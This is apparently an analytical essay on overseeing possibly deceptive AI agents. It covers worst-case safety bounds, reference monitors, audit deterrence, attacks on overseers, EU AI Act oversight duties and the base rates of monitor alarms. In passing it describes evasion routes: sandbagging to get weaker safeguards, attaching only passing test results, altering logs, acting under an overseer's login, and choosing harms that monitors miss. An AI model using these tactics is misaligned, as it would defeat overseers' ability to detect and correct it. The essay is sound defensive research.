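With templates, designers can also calculate how much an agent could leak. Suppose an agent sends exactly one email a day, at a fixed time and to a fixed address, and can choose only which of 16 meeting slots to propose. Each email can carry at most four bits of information (2⁴ = 16). Over a year, the agent can leak at most 1,460 bits, or fewer than 200 characters of ordinary text, regardless of its abilities or goals.

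The weakest part of the new constraint is probably the authorised person, who might release a document without knowing what the agent has hidden in it. Releasing fewer documents and using plainer formats would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Matching safeguards to a model's capabilities

The second constraint, SC-4a from Carlucci and colleagues, requires safeguards to match or exceed the "actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the deployed model at all times. If the safeguards fall short, SC-4b requires the system to detect the mismatch, then either upgrade them or restrict the model to what they can cover.

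These constraints already describe a state of the system, which is an advantage over the rule about leaks. But they refer to a model's "actual" capabilities, which nobody can observe directly. The company estimates them with tests, so a model that deliberately does badly (known as sandbagging) could get weaker safeguards. SC-4b would not help, because the company would see no mismatch to correct.

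Another of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints, SC-7a, requires a company to keep its evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independent of the system it is evaluating. This should prevent a model from rewriting its own tests, but the model can still lower its score without changing them.

Autonomy is the easier half to fix, because the company can set it directly. The software that runs the agent can limit how many actions the agent takes between human checkpoints, and can count them itself. Without a limit, the number of actions between checkpoints grows with the length of the task, and some agents in Carlucci and colleagues' generic company work for a day at a time.

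For capabilities, the company can replace "actual" with "the highest level it cannot rule out". A high test score can then raise the estimate, but a low score alone cannot reduce it. Suppose the company requires stricter safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. Its last model completed 60%, and a new one, trained with more computing power, completes 40%. If the company took the new score as the model's actual capability, it could relax its safeguards. Under the revised rule, it would keep them until it could explain the drop with evidence the model had not influenced, such as records showing that developers had removed the relevant material from the training data.

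SC-4b needs a different trigger. At present, nothing happens until someone detects a mismatch. If approval instead expires by itself, nobody has to notice anything for the model to lose access. This would also help when a company installs a new model without recalibrating its monitors. The two constraints together become:

> The company must choose safeguards for the highest capability level it cannot rule out, and a low test score must not by itself reduce that level. Approval for the model's access expires after 90 days, or sooner if the model changes. Software that the model cannot alter must then withdraw access until the safety team renews approval.

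The 90 days are arbitrary, and people will disagree about what the company can rule out. The rule will also sometimes burden a model that really is weak.

### Bounding the worst case

The difference between the old constraints and the new ones can be put formally. Let H be the hazard and ε the highest acceptable chance of it. Let π stand for a behaviour, meaning a complete rule for what the AI does in every situation, and let π₀ be the behaviour that people have observed. The usual requirement is:

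P(H | π₀) ≤ ε

This means that the hazard is unlikely enough if the AI keeps behaving as it has so far. Now let A be the AI's access, meaning everything it is able to read, change or send, and let Π(A) be the set of all behaviours that this access allows. The stronger requirement is:

max P(H | π) ≤ ε, taken over every π in Π(A)

This means the hazard is unlikely enough even under the worst behaviour available to the AI. The second requirement doesn't depend on how the AI behaved in tests, or on whether it is faulty, compromised or strategic. Removing some of the AI's access can only shrink the set of behaviours available to it, so the maximum probability of the hazard falls or stays the same.

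The two requirements can lead to very different conclusions about the same system. Suppose that in testing an agent tries to send a sensitive file outside the company once in 100,000 tasks, and that a filter misses one such attempt in 1,000, at random. If the agent keeps behaving as it did in testing, a file will leak about once in 100 million tasks. But an agent that made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the gateway cut the agent off after three blocked attempts, the chance would fall to about 0.3%.

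Even 0.3% is too optimistic if the agent can work out what the filter misses, because its first attempt could then succeed every time. Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success against safeguards that rely on AI models, and can tailor the attack to the defence. A gateway that blocks every transfer of a given type avoids the problem.

Doshi and colleagues also came close to checking the stronger requirement directly. They described the calendar agent's tools and data labels in a formal language, then used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one that leaked private data. The program quickly found a leak when no rules limited the flow of data. After the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. Because the search covers every sequence the tools allow up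 to that length, the result does not depend on the agent's aims. But it applies only to the formal model. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules, and a wrong label could still let private data through.

An agent's access also includes the people it can write to. If a reviewer can lift a restriction, the worst case includes the agent persuading the reviewer to lift it, and nobody has a good estimate of how often that would work. The worst-case bound is therefore most reliable for restrictions that the people the agent can write to cannot lift.

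### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers met a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that designers had assumed a "benign environment" in which any violations were accidental. Their controls could limit the effects of errors but could not withstand a malicious user who could write programs.

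Anderson's report recommended basing secure systems on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The design of GCOS III, an operating system of the time, fell short because the hardware check that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory was off most of the time when the operating system was acting on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

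Saltzer and Schroeder call the second requirement complete mediation, in a 1975 paper excerpted in Levchenko's course slides *Principles* (2017). It means checking every access to every object for authority, including during startup, fault recovery and maintenance. They are wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Carlucci and colleagues describe such a case, in which an engineer withdraws a permission but the agent can still use a token issued before the change.

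The rewritten constraints block an action when evidence is missing because of another principle in the same paper, fail-safe defaults, which holds that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to allow it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. A strategic agent that found the second kind of mistake would also have a reason not to report it.

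The monitoring of AI agents in Carlucci and colleagues' generic company does not meet Anderson's requirements.

| Requirement | Monitoring in the generic company |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can tamper with it | Agents can read the code of their own safeguards and are technically able to try to change it |
| It always runs | It misses some activity, and much of it takes place after a session has ended |
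| People can analyse it completely | The first-stage monitor is itself a leading AI model |

Such a monitor is still useful because it may detect suspicious patterns that no simple rule would catch, but it cannot guarantee a worst-case bound. The company's restricted environments and lists of permitted commands are closer to a reference monitor, as long as agents cannot change them.

The company also avoids telling the model where its monitoring has gaps. This may help for a while, but Saltzer and Schroeder argue that protection should not depend on an attacker's ignorance. Depending on ignorance seems especially risky when the agent reads the company's code.

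A reference monitor can check whether an agent is allowed to edit a file, but not whether the edit is good. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for agents, notes that blocking individual unsafe actions may not ensure that the whole task is safe. A company has to rely partly on checking an agent's work to address harm the agent could do with permissions it needs for its job.

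### Audits as a deterrent

A company that can check only some of the work might hope that the risk of getting caught will keep the agent honest. Game theorists model such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to deter someone who could gain by breaking a rule. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies them to arms control and to ticket checks on public transport.

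Suppose an agent gains b from a breach that nobody detects and loses c if the company catches it. The company audits a share a of the agent's actions, and an audit of a breach detects it with probability d. The chance of catching a breach is then ad, and the agent's average gain from a breach is:

b(1 − ad) − c(ad) = b − ad(b + c)

An agent that follows the rule gets zero. A breach therefore does not pay if:

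a ≥ b / (d(b + c))

If b is 1 and c is 4, the company has to catch at least 20% of breaches. If an audit detects half of the breaches it examines, the company must audit 40% of the agent's actions. If an audit detects only 10%, the company would catch only 10% of breaches even if it audited every action. It would then have to improve its audits or raise the agent's loss from 4 to at least 9.

False alarms make deterrence harder because an agent that is sometimes penalized for honest work gains less from honesty. If one in ten audits of honest work wrongly led to the same loss of 4, the required audit rate in the first case would rise from 40% to about 48%.

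The agent must also be unable to predict the audits. In Avenhaus's ticket model, the right probability of checking a passenger is the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors should check 5% of passengers. The figures for Munich roughly fitted this formula, but the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. An agent that could recognise an audit would have the same advantage.

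A company may also be tempted to stop auditing once the agent seems honest, and the agent could then benefit from breaches again. Using a model of arms control, Avenhaus shows that an inspector can induce lawful behaviour by credibly announcing its inspection policy in advance. For an AI company, this would mean committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even after a run of clean results. The company could announce the rate without revealing which actions it will check.

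All of this assumes that the agent has something to lose. A fine deters passengers because they want to keep their money. A company can shut an agent down, retrain it or restrict its access, but the agent loses something only if these measures interfere with something it is pursuing.

The evidence is mixed on whether penalties deter AI agents. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a model like that, a lower expected score may work like a penalty. But in the Hugging Face attack, some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing, so the prospect of failing did not deter them. Shutting down one agent may also be a small loss if thousands of copies share its aim.

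If c is zero, the formula becomes a ≥ 1/d, and the company can meet it only by auditing everything and never missing a breach. A very large gain has nearly the same effect. If b is 100 and c is 4, the company must catch 96% of breaches. Since nobody knows these values for an AI, it would be unwise to rely on deterrence where a single breach would be disastrous. Preventive controls, such as a gateway that blocks a transfer, work even if the agent loses nothing by trying again.

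### Can anyone prove such constraints, and is the system still useful?

A constraint on every possible behaviour is hard to prove, and critics might say it is impossible. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that it had proved extremely hard to build a system that prevented all unauthorised actions, and they linked this to the requirement being negative. To show that nobody can misuse a system, the designer has to rule out every route to misuse, whereas one example is enough to show that the system can do something.

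The proof can be about a simpler program instead of the AI. Engineers may well be able to prove that "the gateway never forwards a file without a label", because the gateway is a small program, whereas "no secret will ever leave the company" is probably impossible to prove. They then have to argue separately that the labels are right and that no other route exists. Some uncertainty remains, but most of it is about things people can inspect rather than the AI's intentions.

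Someone also has to translate the company's policy into formal rules, which can introduce mistakes. One team had a language model draft the rules, then checked them by hand against the written policy. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 rules per set. When the team audited the results, they still had to correct some rules and add others that were missing.

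The other complaint is that strict constraints would make an agent useless. He and colleagues tested this with four models on 207 tasks, which involved airline bookings, retail orders, and work with files and documents. Their system checks a plan before the agent starts, then blocks any step that would break a rule and uses the plan to show the agent what it could do instead. These are the results for the strongest model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6:

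| Tasks | Completed without the system | Completed without the system and without breaking a rule | Completed with the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the first two sets, the agent completed more tasks with the system than without it. On the third set, completions fell by more than a third, but the agent had broken a rule in most of the tasks it completed without the system. The cost per airline task rose from about $0.32 to $0.80, while the cost of the file and document tasks fell by more than half.

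With the system in place, no model broke a rule on any task, largely because He and colleagues scored the agents by the same rules that the system enforced. Checking the plans was not enough, since two smaller models with checked plans still committed 12 and 22 violations on the airline tasks. These fell to zero only when He and colleagues added the part that blocks forbidden steps.

None of the tests involved an AI trying to defeat the rules, so they are better evidence about the drawbacks of constraints than about protection against an adversary. Those drawbacks also depend on how well people can define the job. Doshi and colleagues concentrate on agents with narrow tasks because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose agent. They accept that some high-stakes settings may call for agents with very little autonomy, or for no agent at all.

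## When the AI supplies the evidence by which it is judged

A gateway can block a file without relying on the agent's account of it, but an engineer judging the quality of the agent's code needs evidence, and much of that evidence comes from the agent: its summary of the changes, the test results it attached, and its answers to questions.

Deception can corrupt the overseer's process model even when the feedback looks perfect. An agent can fill in every field of a report and deliver it on time through a working channel, but choose the contents to mislead. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) lists the usual faults of feedback in a control loop as missing, late, inaccurate or incorrect. A lie would count as incorrect feedback, but an agent can also deceive without writing anything incorrect.

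Suppose an agent has run 40 tests on its code and four failed. It attaches ten results, all of them real passes. If it had picked the ten at random, the chance that all were passes would be only 30%, and with 20 results it would fall to 5%. An engineer who assumes a random selection will therefore take 20 clean results as good evidence that the code works. But an agent that picks the results can show up to 36 passes without showing a failure. The engineer would see a failure only by requesting at least 37 results, and may not know that there were 40.

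The usual repairs for poor feedback do not help here.

| Fault in the feedback | Usual repair | Effect of the repair if the agent is deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing: no test results arrive | Require the agent to attach them | The agent attaches favourable ones |
| Late: the results describe yesterday's code | Have the agent report more often | The favourable account arrives sooner |
| Noisy: the results vary from run to run | Average several runs | The average has the same slant as each report |

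A clearer display can even do harm by removing a reason to look further. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian behind the car from one who realises they don't know and may therefore check. Missing or noisy feedback often leaves an overseer similarly aware that they lack information, whereas deceptive feedback makes them confident in a false belief.

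Suppose an engineer finds the agent's reports confusing, so she checks 30% of them against the raw records. After a clearer layout is introduced, she checks only 5%. This saves a lot of time if the agent is honest. But if the agent misreports 100 changes, and a check always exposes a false report, she will catch about 5 of them instead of 30. The new layout would not cause this harm if the display drew on records that the agent could not influence.

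### How an overseer comes to believe a false report

Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten point out in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (2021) that Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook gives analysts little guidance on how people perceive and decide. France extended STPA to provide some in *Engineering for humans*. To understand why unsafe behaviour may look appropriate to a person at the time, the analyst asks how the person chose an action, what they believed about the system, and how they came to believe it. In *Engineering for Humans* (2017), France and Thomas applied the extension to the Air France 447 accident to study how the pilots controlled the aircraft's pitch during stall recovery.

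Green and colleagues used it on a car that parks itself. In one unsafe control action, the driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may have a false belief about the system's state, behaviour or surroundings. The same categories fit an engineer who approves a deletion, though the examples in the last column do not come from Green and colleagues.

| What the belief is about | Driver | Engineer |
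| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Thinks the parking system is on when it is off | Thinks the agent is working in the test environment when it is in the live one |
| Behaviour | Thinks the system will brake by itself | Thinks the agent always mentions live data in its requests |
| Surroundings | Thinks there is no obstacle | Thinks the backups are on another volume |

The analyst then asks where the belief came from. In the parking case, the system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed the change but not understood it. A louder chime or a plainer message could fix these problems. The deceived engineer, however, notices the agent's report and understands it. An analyst studying an untrusted AI should therefore also ask who chose the information the engineer saw, and whether the engineer would have seen the same report if its claims were false,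 because in that case the report is not evidence.

People can also fail to act when all their beliefs are true. A driver who knows that the system has not reacted to an obstacle may still wait for it to brake, or may not know that the brake pedal works during parking. Green and colleagues compared four versions of the system and found that more automation did not reduce the number of ways the driver could go wrong. As the computer took over more of the parking, the driver's possible unsafe control actions went from 42 to 44, while the computer's rose from 5 to 28.

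In France's prompts, as summarised by Phillips and colleagues, analysts consider what information stands out most and how much effort it takes to get the rest. An agent's summary may take a minute to read and the raw logs an hour. A deceptive agent can benefit from this difference without breaking any rule, so making the logs easier to search is a better use of design effort than polishing the summary.

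Phillips and colleagues studied truck drivers at a Dutch port who ignored signs diverting them from closed container terminals. Their analysis suggests that some drivers may want to see the terminal for themselves, or may remember that the signs have been wrong before. Checking in person causes traffic jams at the port, but the same habit would help someone overseeing an untrusted AI, provided they can check evidence that the AI did not arrange.

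### Explanations that win approval

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes language that gets someone to act from language that helps them understand. Problems arise when an agent produces something that looks like an explanation but is shaped to win approval. For example, an agent might report that two edits to the same code conflicted and that it kept the newer version. A reader can't tell from the report alone whether this is a true account or an explanation worded to avoid further questions.

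Explanations can mislead people even when nobody intends them to. Lumbroso cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later work on language models found the same pattern, but people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. These findings fit Carlucci and colleagues' concern about reviewers who read the agent's rationale before judging its code.

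Lumbroso proposes that an agent should state, for every consequential choice, what would have made it choose differently. For example, the agent might write that it kept the newer version because the older one still used a function that no longer exists. A reviewer can check this by looking at the older version. A deceptive agent could make up a condition, but the check might expose it.

The proposal is less useful against omissions. It may be true that the older version used the missing function, even if the newer one also contains a backdoor. A reviewer who confirms this stated reason learns nothing about the backdoor and may feel more confident. The evidence for the proposal is also thin, consisting mainly of Lumbroso's own projects, presented as illustrations without a comparison group.

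### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. They do not need perfect knowledge.
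- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander undermines this.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Deception undermines epistemic access and can leave the other three conditions intact. The engineer has a working stop button, is alert and means well, but sees no reason to press the button. A company that surveyed its overseers might find nothing wrong, because a successfully deceived person believes they understand the situation.

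Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, an engineer who approved a harmful change because of a false report is not morally responsible for the harm if they had no practical way to find out the truth, though the company may still blame them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means.

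Gaube and colleagues recommend supplementing checks of individual outputs with slower layers of oversight, including one in which people review data gathered over days or weeks. This could help against deception if the data come from a source other than the AI. Suppose an agent reports that 98% of its changes work, while the customer support team's records show that 10% of them caused complaints. The company could notice the discrepancy even if no single report looked suspicious. But this kind of check comes too late to prevent an irreversible deletion.

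### Attacks on the overseer

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines how someone could deliberately defeat each of the four conditions. The team, led by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats oversight as a computer application and checks it against a standard list of attack types, such as using a false identity or tampering with data. The table regroups the main threats they identify by attack route.

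| Condition | Through the AI | Through the communication channel | Through the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic access | An attacker poisons the training data, or the AI alters logs to hide what it did | An attacker floods the oversight software with traffic until it stops working | None listed |
| Causal power | The AI gains enough privileges to override interventions | An attacker cuts the overseer's connection to the AI | None listed |
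| Self-control | The AI acts under the overseer's login | An attacker intercepts the login details | Phishing or coercion |
| Fitting intentions | None listed | None listed | Bribery |

Stolen logins are classified under self-control because the system attributes the thief's actions to the overseer, who no longer controls what they appear to do. This stretches Sterz and colleagues' definition, but the practical point is sound, since a log of approvals is weak evidence if the agent could have entered some of them.

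Ditz and colleagues describe three attacks that a misaligned AI could mount without an outside attacker: using an overseer's login, hiding forbidden actions by changing the logs, and limiting the overseer's ability to intervene. They argue that an AI using a stolen login would not threaten confidentiality, because it would not expose data outside the application. That seems too optimistic for an agent that can send messages out, and Mylius lists data leaks among the hazards.

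All three attacks require access that a designer can try to withhold, but a misleading report requires only the channel the agent is supposed to use, so it does not fit easily into a list of security breaches. This partly explains the empty cells in the table. Mylius's persuaded auditor, for instance, would belong under epistemic access, as an attack by the AI through the person. An agent might also weaken an overseer's intention to step in by convincing them that it would be wrong.

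In the team's diagram of a typical system, the AI sends data about its operation to the overseers, who feed it into software that advises them on what to do. The software could be perfectly secure and still give bad advice, because it depends on the AI's data. The overseers' only other information about the AI's performance comes directly from users. In one example, an AI suggests diagnoses from scans of patients' retinas, and the doctors who oversee it also talk to the patients, so they can find out that a patient's sight is getting worse without relying on the AI's data.

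Ditz and colleagues recommend six measures, which they call a minimal set:

| Measure | Use against an AI that deceives its overseers |
| --- | --- |
| Intrusion detection | May reveal an agent using someone else's login, if the agent cannot alter the detector's records |
| Encryption | Keeps outsiders from changing the agent's report, but the agent wrote the report |
| Network management | Keeps the channel open, whether the reports are true or false |
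| Transparency about components and training data | May help people find poisoned data or a hidden dependency |
| Training for overseers | Covers phishing, coercion and bribery, and would need to add plausible but false AI reports |
| Red teaming, in which a group simulates attacks | Could include false reports if the group thinks of them |

The last column is an assessment of how the measures would carry over. Ditz and colleagues did not test them, and leave ranking threats by ease and damage to whoever analyses a real system.

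### What European law asks of the overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of certain products and some systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent at a small software company, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, would probably not count as high-risk.

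Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes enabling overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias in any EU law. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

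The general duty applies whether or not the system is honest. If an AI deceives the people overseeing it, they are not overseeing it effectively, and a regulator could reasonably say so. The provision on automation bias differs because it locates the problem in the overseer's habits. An overseer who is aware of the risk of relying too much on an honest system's output can check that output against other evidence. If a deceptive system also supplies the other evidence, an aware overseer may have doubts but cannot settle them. Even with an honest system, awareness is a weak remedy, since neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias in the earlier research.

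Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls only on the provider, even though the bias depends on both design and working conditions. They add that the duty is hard to enforce, because proving that bias affected a decision often requires knowing what the right decision was. Deception would make this even harder to prove if the case records came from the AI. The provider and the deployer would also have to cooperate, since the provider can test the model for deception while the deployer knows what happened after its staff accepted the output.

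As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The postponed parts of the Act include the section containing Article 14, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

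The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to the problem. It lists deception among the sources of loss of control, so it treats the model, as well as the person watching it, as a possible reason for oversight to fail. But Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps model providers demonstrate compliance with the Act. The underlying duties have applied since August 2025 and have been enforceable since August 2026. They fall on model providers, so a hospital does not take them on by using a diagnostic system that its doctors oversee.

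Technical standards could connect the two sets of rules. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards for high-risk systems to refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Drafters could also require providers to show that overseers can catch a plausible false report, and to name the evidence the overseers would use.

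## Trust, distrust and suspicion in the overseer

Overseers don't have time to check every report against independent evidence, so they have to decide which ones to accept. Human-factors researchers usually study this decision as a matter of trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable.

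Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it while it is failing. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers trusted them too little and lost their benefits. Lee and See also want trust to be specific. For example, an engineer might reasonably trust an agent to rename variables but not to delete data.

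### What a clean record can show

Lee and See say that three kinds of information support trust: performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why people built it). Performance is usually the easiest to observe, and a good record is strong evidence of reliability if the machine's failures are accidental.

A record of harmless work is much weaker evidence about an agent that may be waiting for the right moment than about one that may simply be faulty. Suppose a company believes that a new agent is probably sound, but has a 10% chance of being faulty, in which case it does harm in one task in 100. The company also believes there is a 1% chance that the agent is waiting, in which case it behaves perfectly until a particular opportunity arises. The agent then completes 500 tasks without doing harm, and the opportunity does not arise.

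| The agent is | Probability before | Chance of 500 clean tasks | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 89% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Faulty | 10% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Waiting | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

From the record, the company can almost rule out the fault, but the agent is slightly more likely to be waiting than the company first thought. Another 5,000 clean tasks of the same kind would barely change either estimate. The record would be more informative if the agent had passed up opportunities that a waiting agent would have taken, but the company would have to know which opportunities those were. A good record could even be part of an attack. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) cites the hypothesis that a compromised model may earn trust with helpful actions so that it can do more harm later.

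Information about purpose has a similar weakness, because a strategic component's aim may differ from the one its designers intended. Lee and See wrote that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers, which would let an operator learn its purpose from a description. They also observed that a person may behave well to win a favourable response, and saw no equivalent in machines. The late version of o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded, which suggests that some machines now do something similar.

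### Suspicion, distrust and doubt

An overseer who cannot rely on the record needs another way to notice that something is wrong. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, in *The construct of suspicion*, define state suspicion as uncertainty, extra thought about what is going on (such as looking for other explanations of a discrepancy), and a perception of possible ill intent, all occurring at once. The word "state" distinguishes this passing condition from a suspicious personality.

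Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017), in *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation*, describe suspicious people as suspending judgement while they collect evidence. People who distrust a machine have already made up their minds. (Lee and See use "distrust" differently, for any trust that falls short of what the machine deserves.) Doubt about competence lacks the third component, the possibility of ill intent. Here is how an engineer might react to a ten-minute gap in an agent's log:

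| State | What the engineer thinks | What the engineer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | The gap is probably nothing | Carries on |
| Doubt about competence | The agent may have crashed | Looks for a bug |
| State suspicion | The agent may have crashed, or may have hidden something | Compares the log with the network's records |
| Distrust | The agent hides things | Stops using the agent |

Bobko and colleagues concluded that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it. In an experiment reported by Calhoun and colleagues, 261 students chose routes for a simulated military convoy with advice from an automated system. All the students learned in training that enemy agents might have hacked the system. The system always recommended the best route to some students, always the worst to others, and a mixture to the rest.

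The system that always gave bad advice aroused the most suspicion. The researchers had expected the system that mixed good and bad advice to do so, because it was the hardest to predict. Suspicion also tended to fall as the researchers gave students more to do, such as calculating fuel needs by hand within 15 seconds. Both effects were small. The quality of the advice accounted for about 5% of the variation in suspicion, and workload for about 3%.

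Both findings suggest that a competent adversary that gives excellent advice until the one occasion that matters would probably arouse little suspicion, even in overseers who had been warned. A busy overseer would be even less likely to become suspicious.

### Thirty-two officers and an unmanned vehicle

Suspicion is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*. Thirty-two Air Force officers each took part in eight simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle, which came under cyberattack in some of the missions. The officers had an automated aid, the "Sentinel", that was supposed to detect attacks but sometimes missed one or raised a false alarm.

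Higher suspicion went with worse performance, measured by how desirable the officer's decision was and how long it took. An alert alone did not make officers more suspicious, but an alert combined with an attack did. In the doctoral dissertation *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay suggests that an alert prompts people to search more widely for information, and that what they find may then make them suspicious.

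When an attack came without an alert, officers still grew more suspicious. They looked for more information and took longer to respond, and their decisions varied widely. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2% of responses to these missed attacks as less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliant on the system. Officers handled false alarms much better, with 95.3% of responses rated highly desirable. These percentages fit 64 responses of each kind, or two per officer, which would make the counts 11, 14 and 61 respectively.

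The experiment does not show that suspicion caused the poor decisions. A missed attack gives an officer more reason to be suspicious and makes the right decision harder to find, so the difficulty of the situation could explain both the suspicion and the poor decisions. The findings on speed are also hard to reconcile. Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which would mean that the more suspicious officers responded faster, unless a higher time score meant a quicker response.

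Outsiders attacked and compromised the vehicle, and the Sentinel made mistakes but was not working against the officers. The attacks also left signs that officers could notice without an alert. A hostile AI would have reason to avoid leaving such signs, and to suppress alerts if it could influence them. The 17.2% and 21.9% figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how people would perform against a hostile AI. People would probably still tend to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

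The good results on false alarms may not last through months of work. Lee and See cite research in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, although gossip counteracted this by making false alarms seem rarer than they were.

### Why most alarms are false

*Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* proposes using a language model as the monitor. It uses data from a 25-round trivia game that three people played with a malicious AI, and tests whether a language model can detect the AI's hostile intent from patterns of action alone. An automated monitor doesn't get bored, but it still raises false alarms, which can greatly outnumber true alarms when harm is rare.

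Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions. The chance that an alarm is real is:

P(harmful | alarm) = 90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

The table shows how this changes with a different monitor or a more careful adversary.

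| Case | Alarms per 100,000 actions | Real alarms | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original monitor | 5,085 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Monitor flags every harmful action | 5,095 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Monitor flags only 1% of harmless actions | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless actions | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| Agent chooses kinds of harm that the original monitor flags only 10% of the time | 5,005 | 10 | 0.2% |

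Reducing false alarms raises an alarm's credibility far more than catching the last few harmful actions does. But making a given monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms usually makes it miss more harm. In the last row, the number of alarms hardly changes even though the monitor has become nearly useless, so a company could not detect the problem by counting alarms.

An overseer who dismissed every alarm from the original monitor would be right 98% of the time. But an action that triggers an alarm is still about 18 times as likely to be harmful as the average action, and the absence of an alarm reduces the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company spends about 4.7 hours on reviews for each harmful action the monitor flags. A company without enough time to review every alarm should start with alarms for irreversible actions.

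### What rare targets do to attention

The 4.7 hours are useful only if the reviewer recognises the real alarm among roughly 56. People are bad at finding rare things, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, and less because they get worse at telling targets from other items. They may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport screeners show similar patterns to novices.

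If reviewers missed 35% of the real alarms, the company would catch about 59 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 90. But the 35% comes from experiments on searching through images, and the rate could be quite different for code.

Very rare targets can be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A harmful action that occurs 0.1% of the time would be in the second group. Any particular kind of sabotage would be rarer still, just as each sign of cancer on a mammogram is rarer than cancer.

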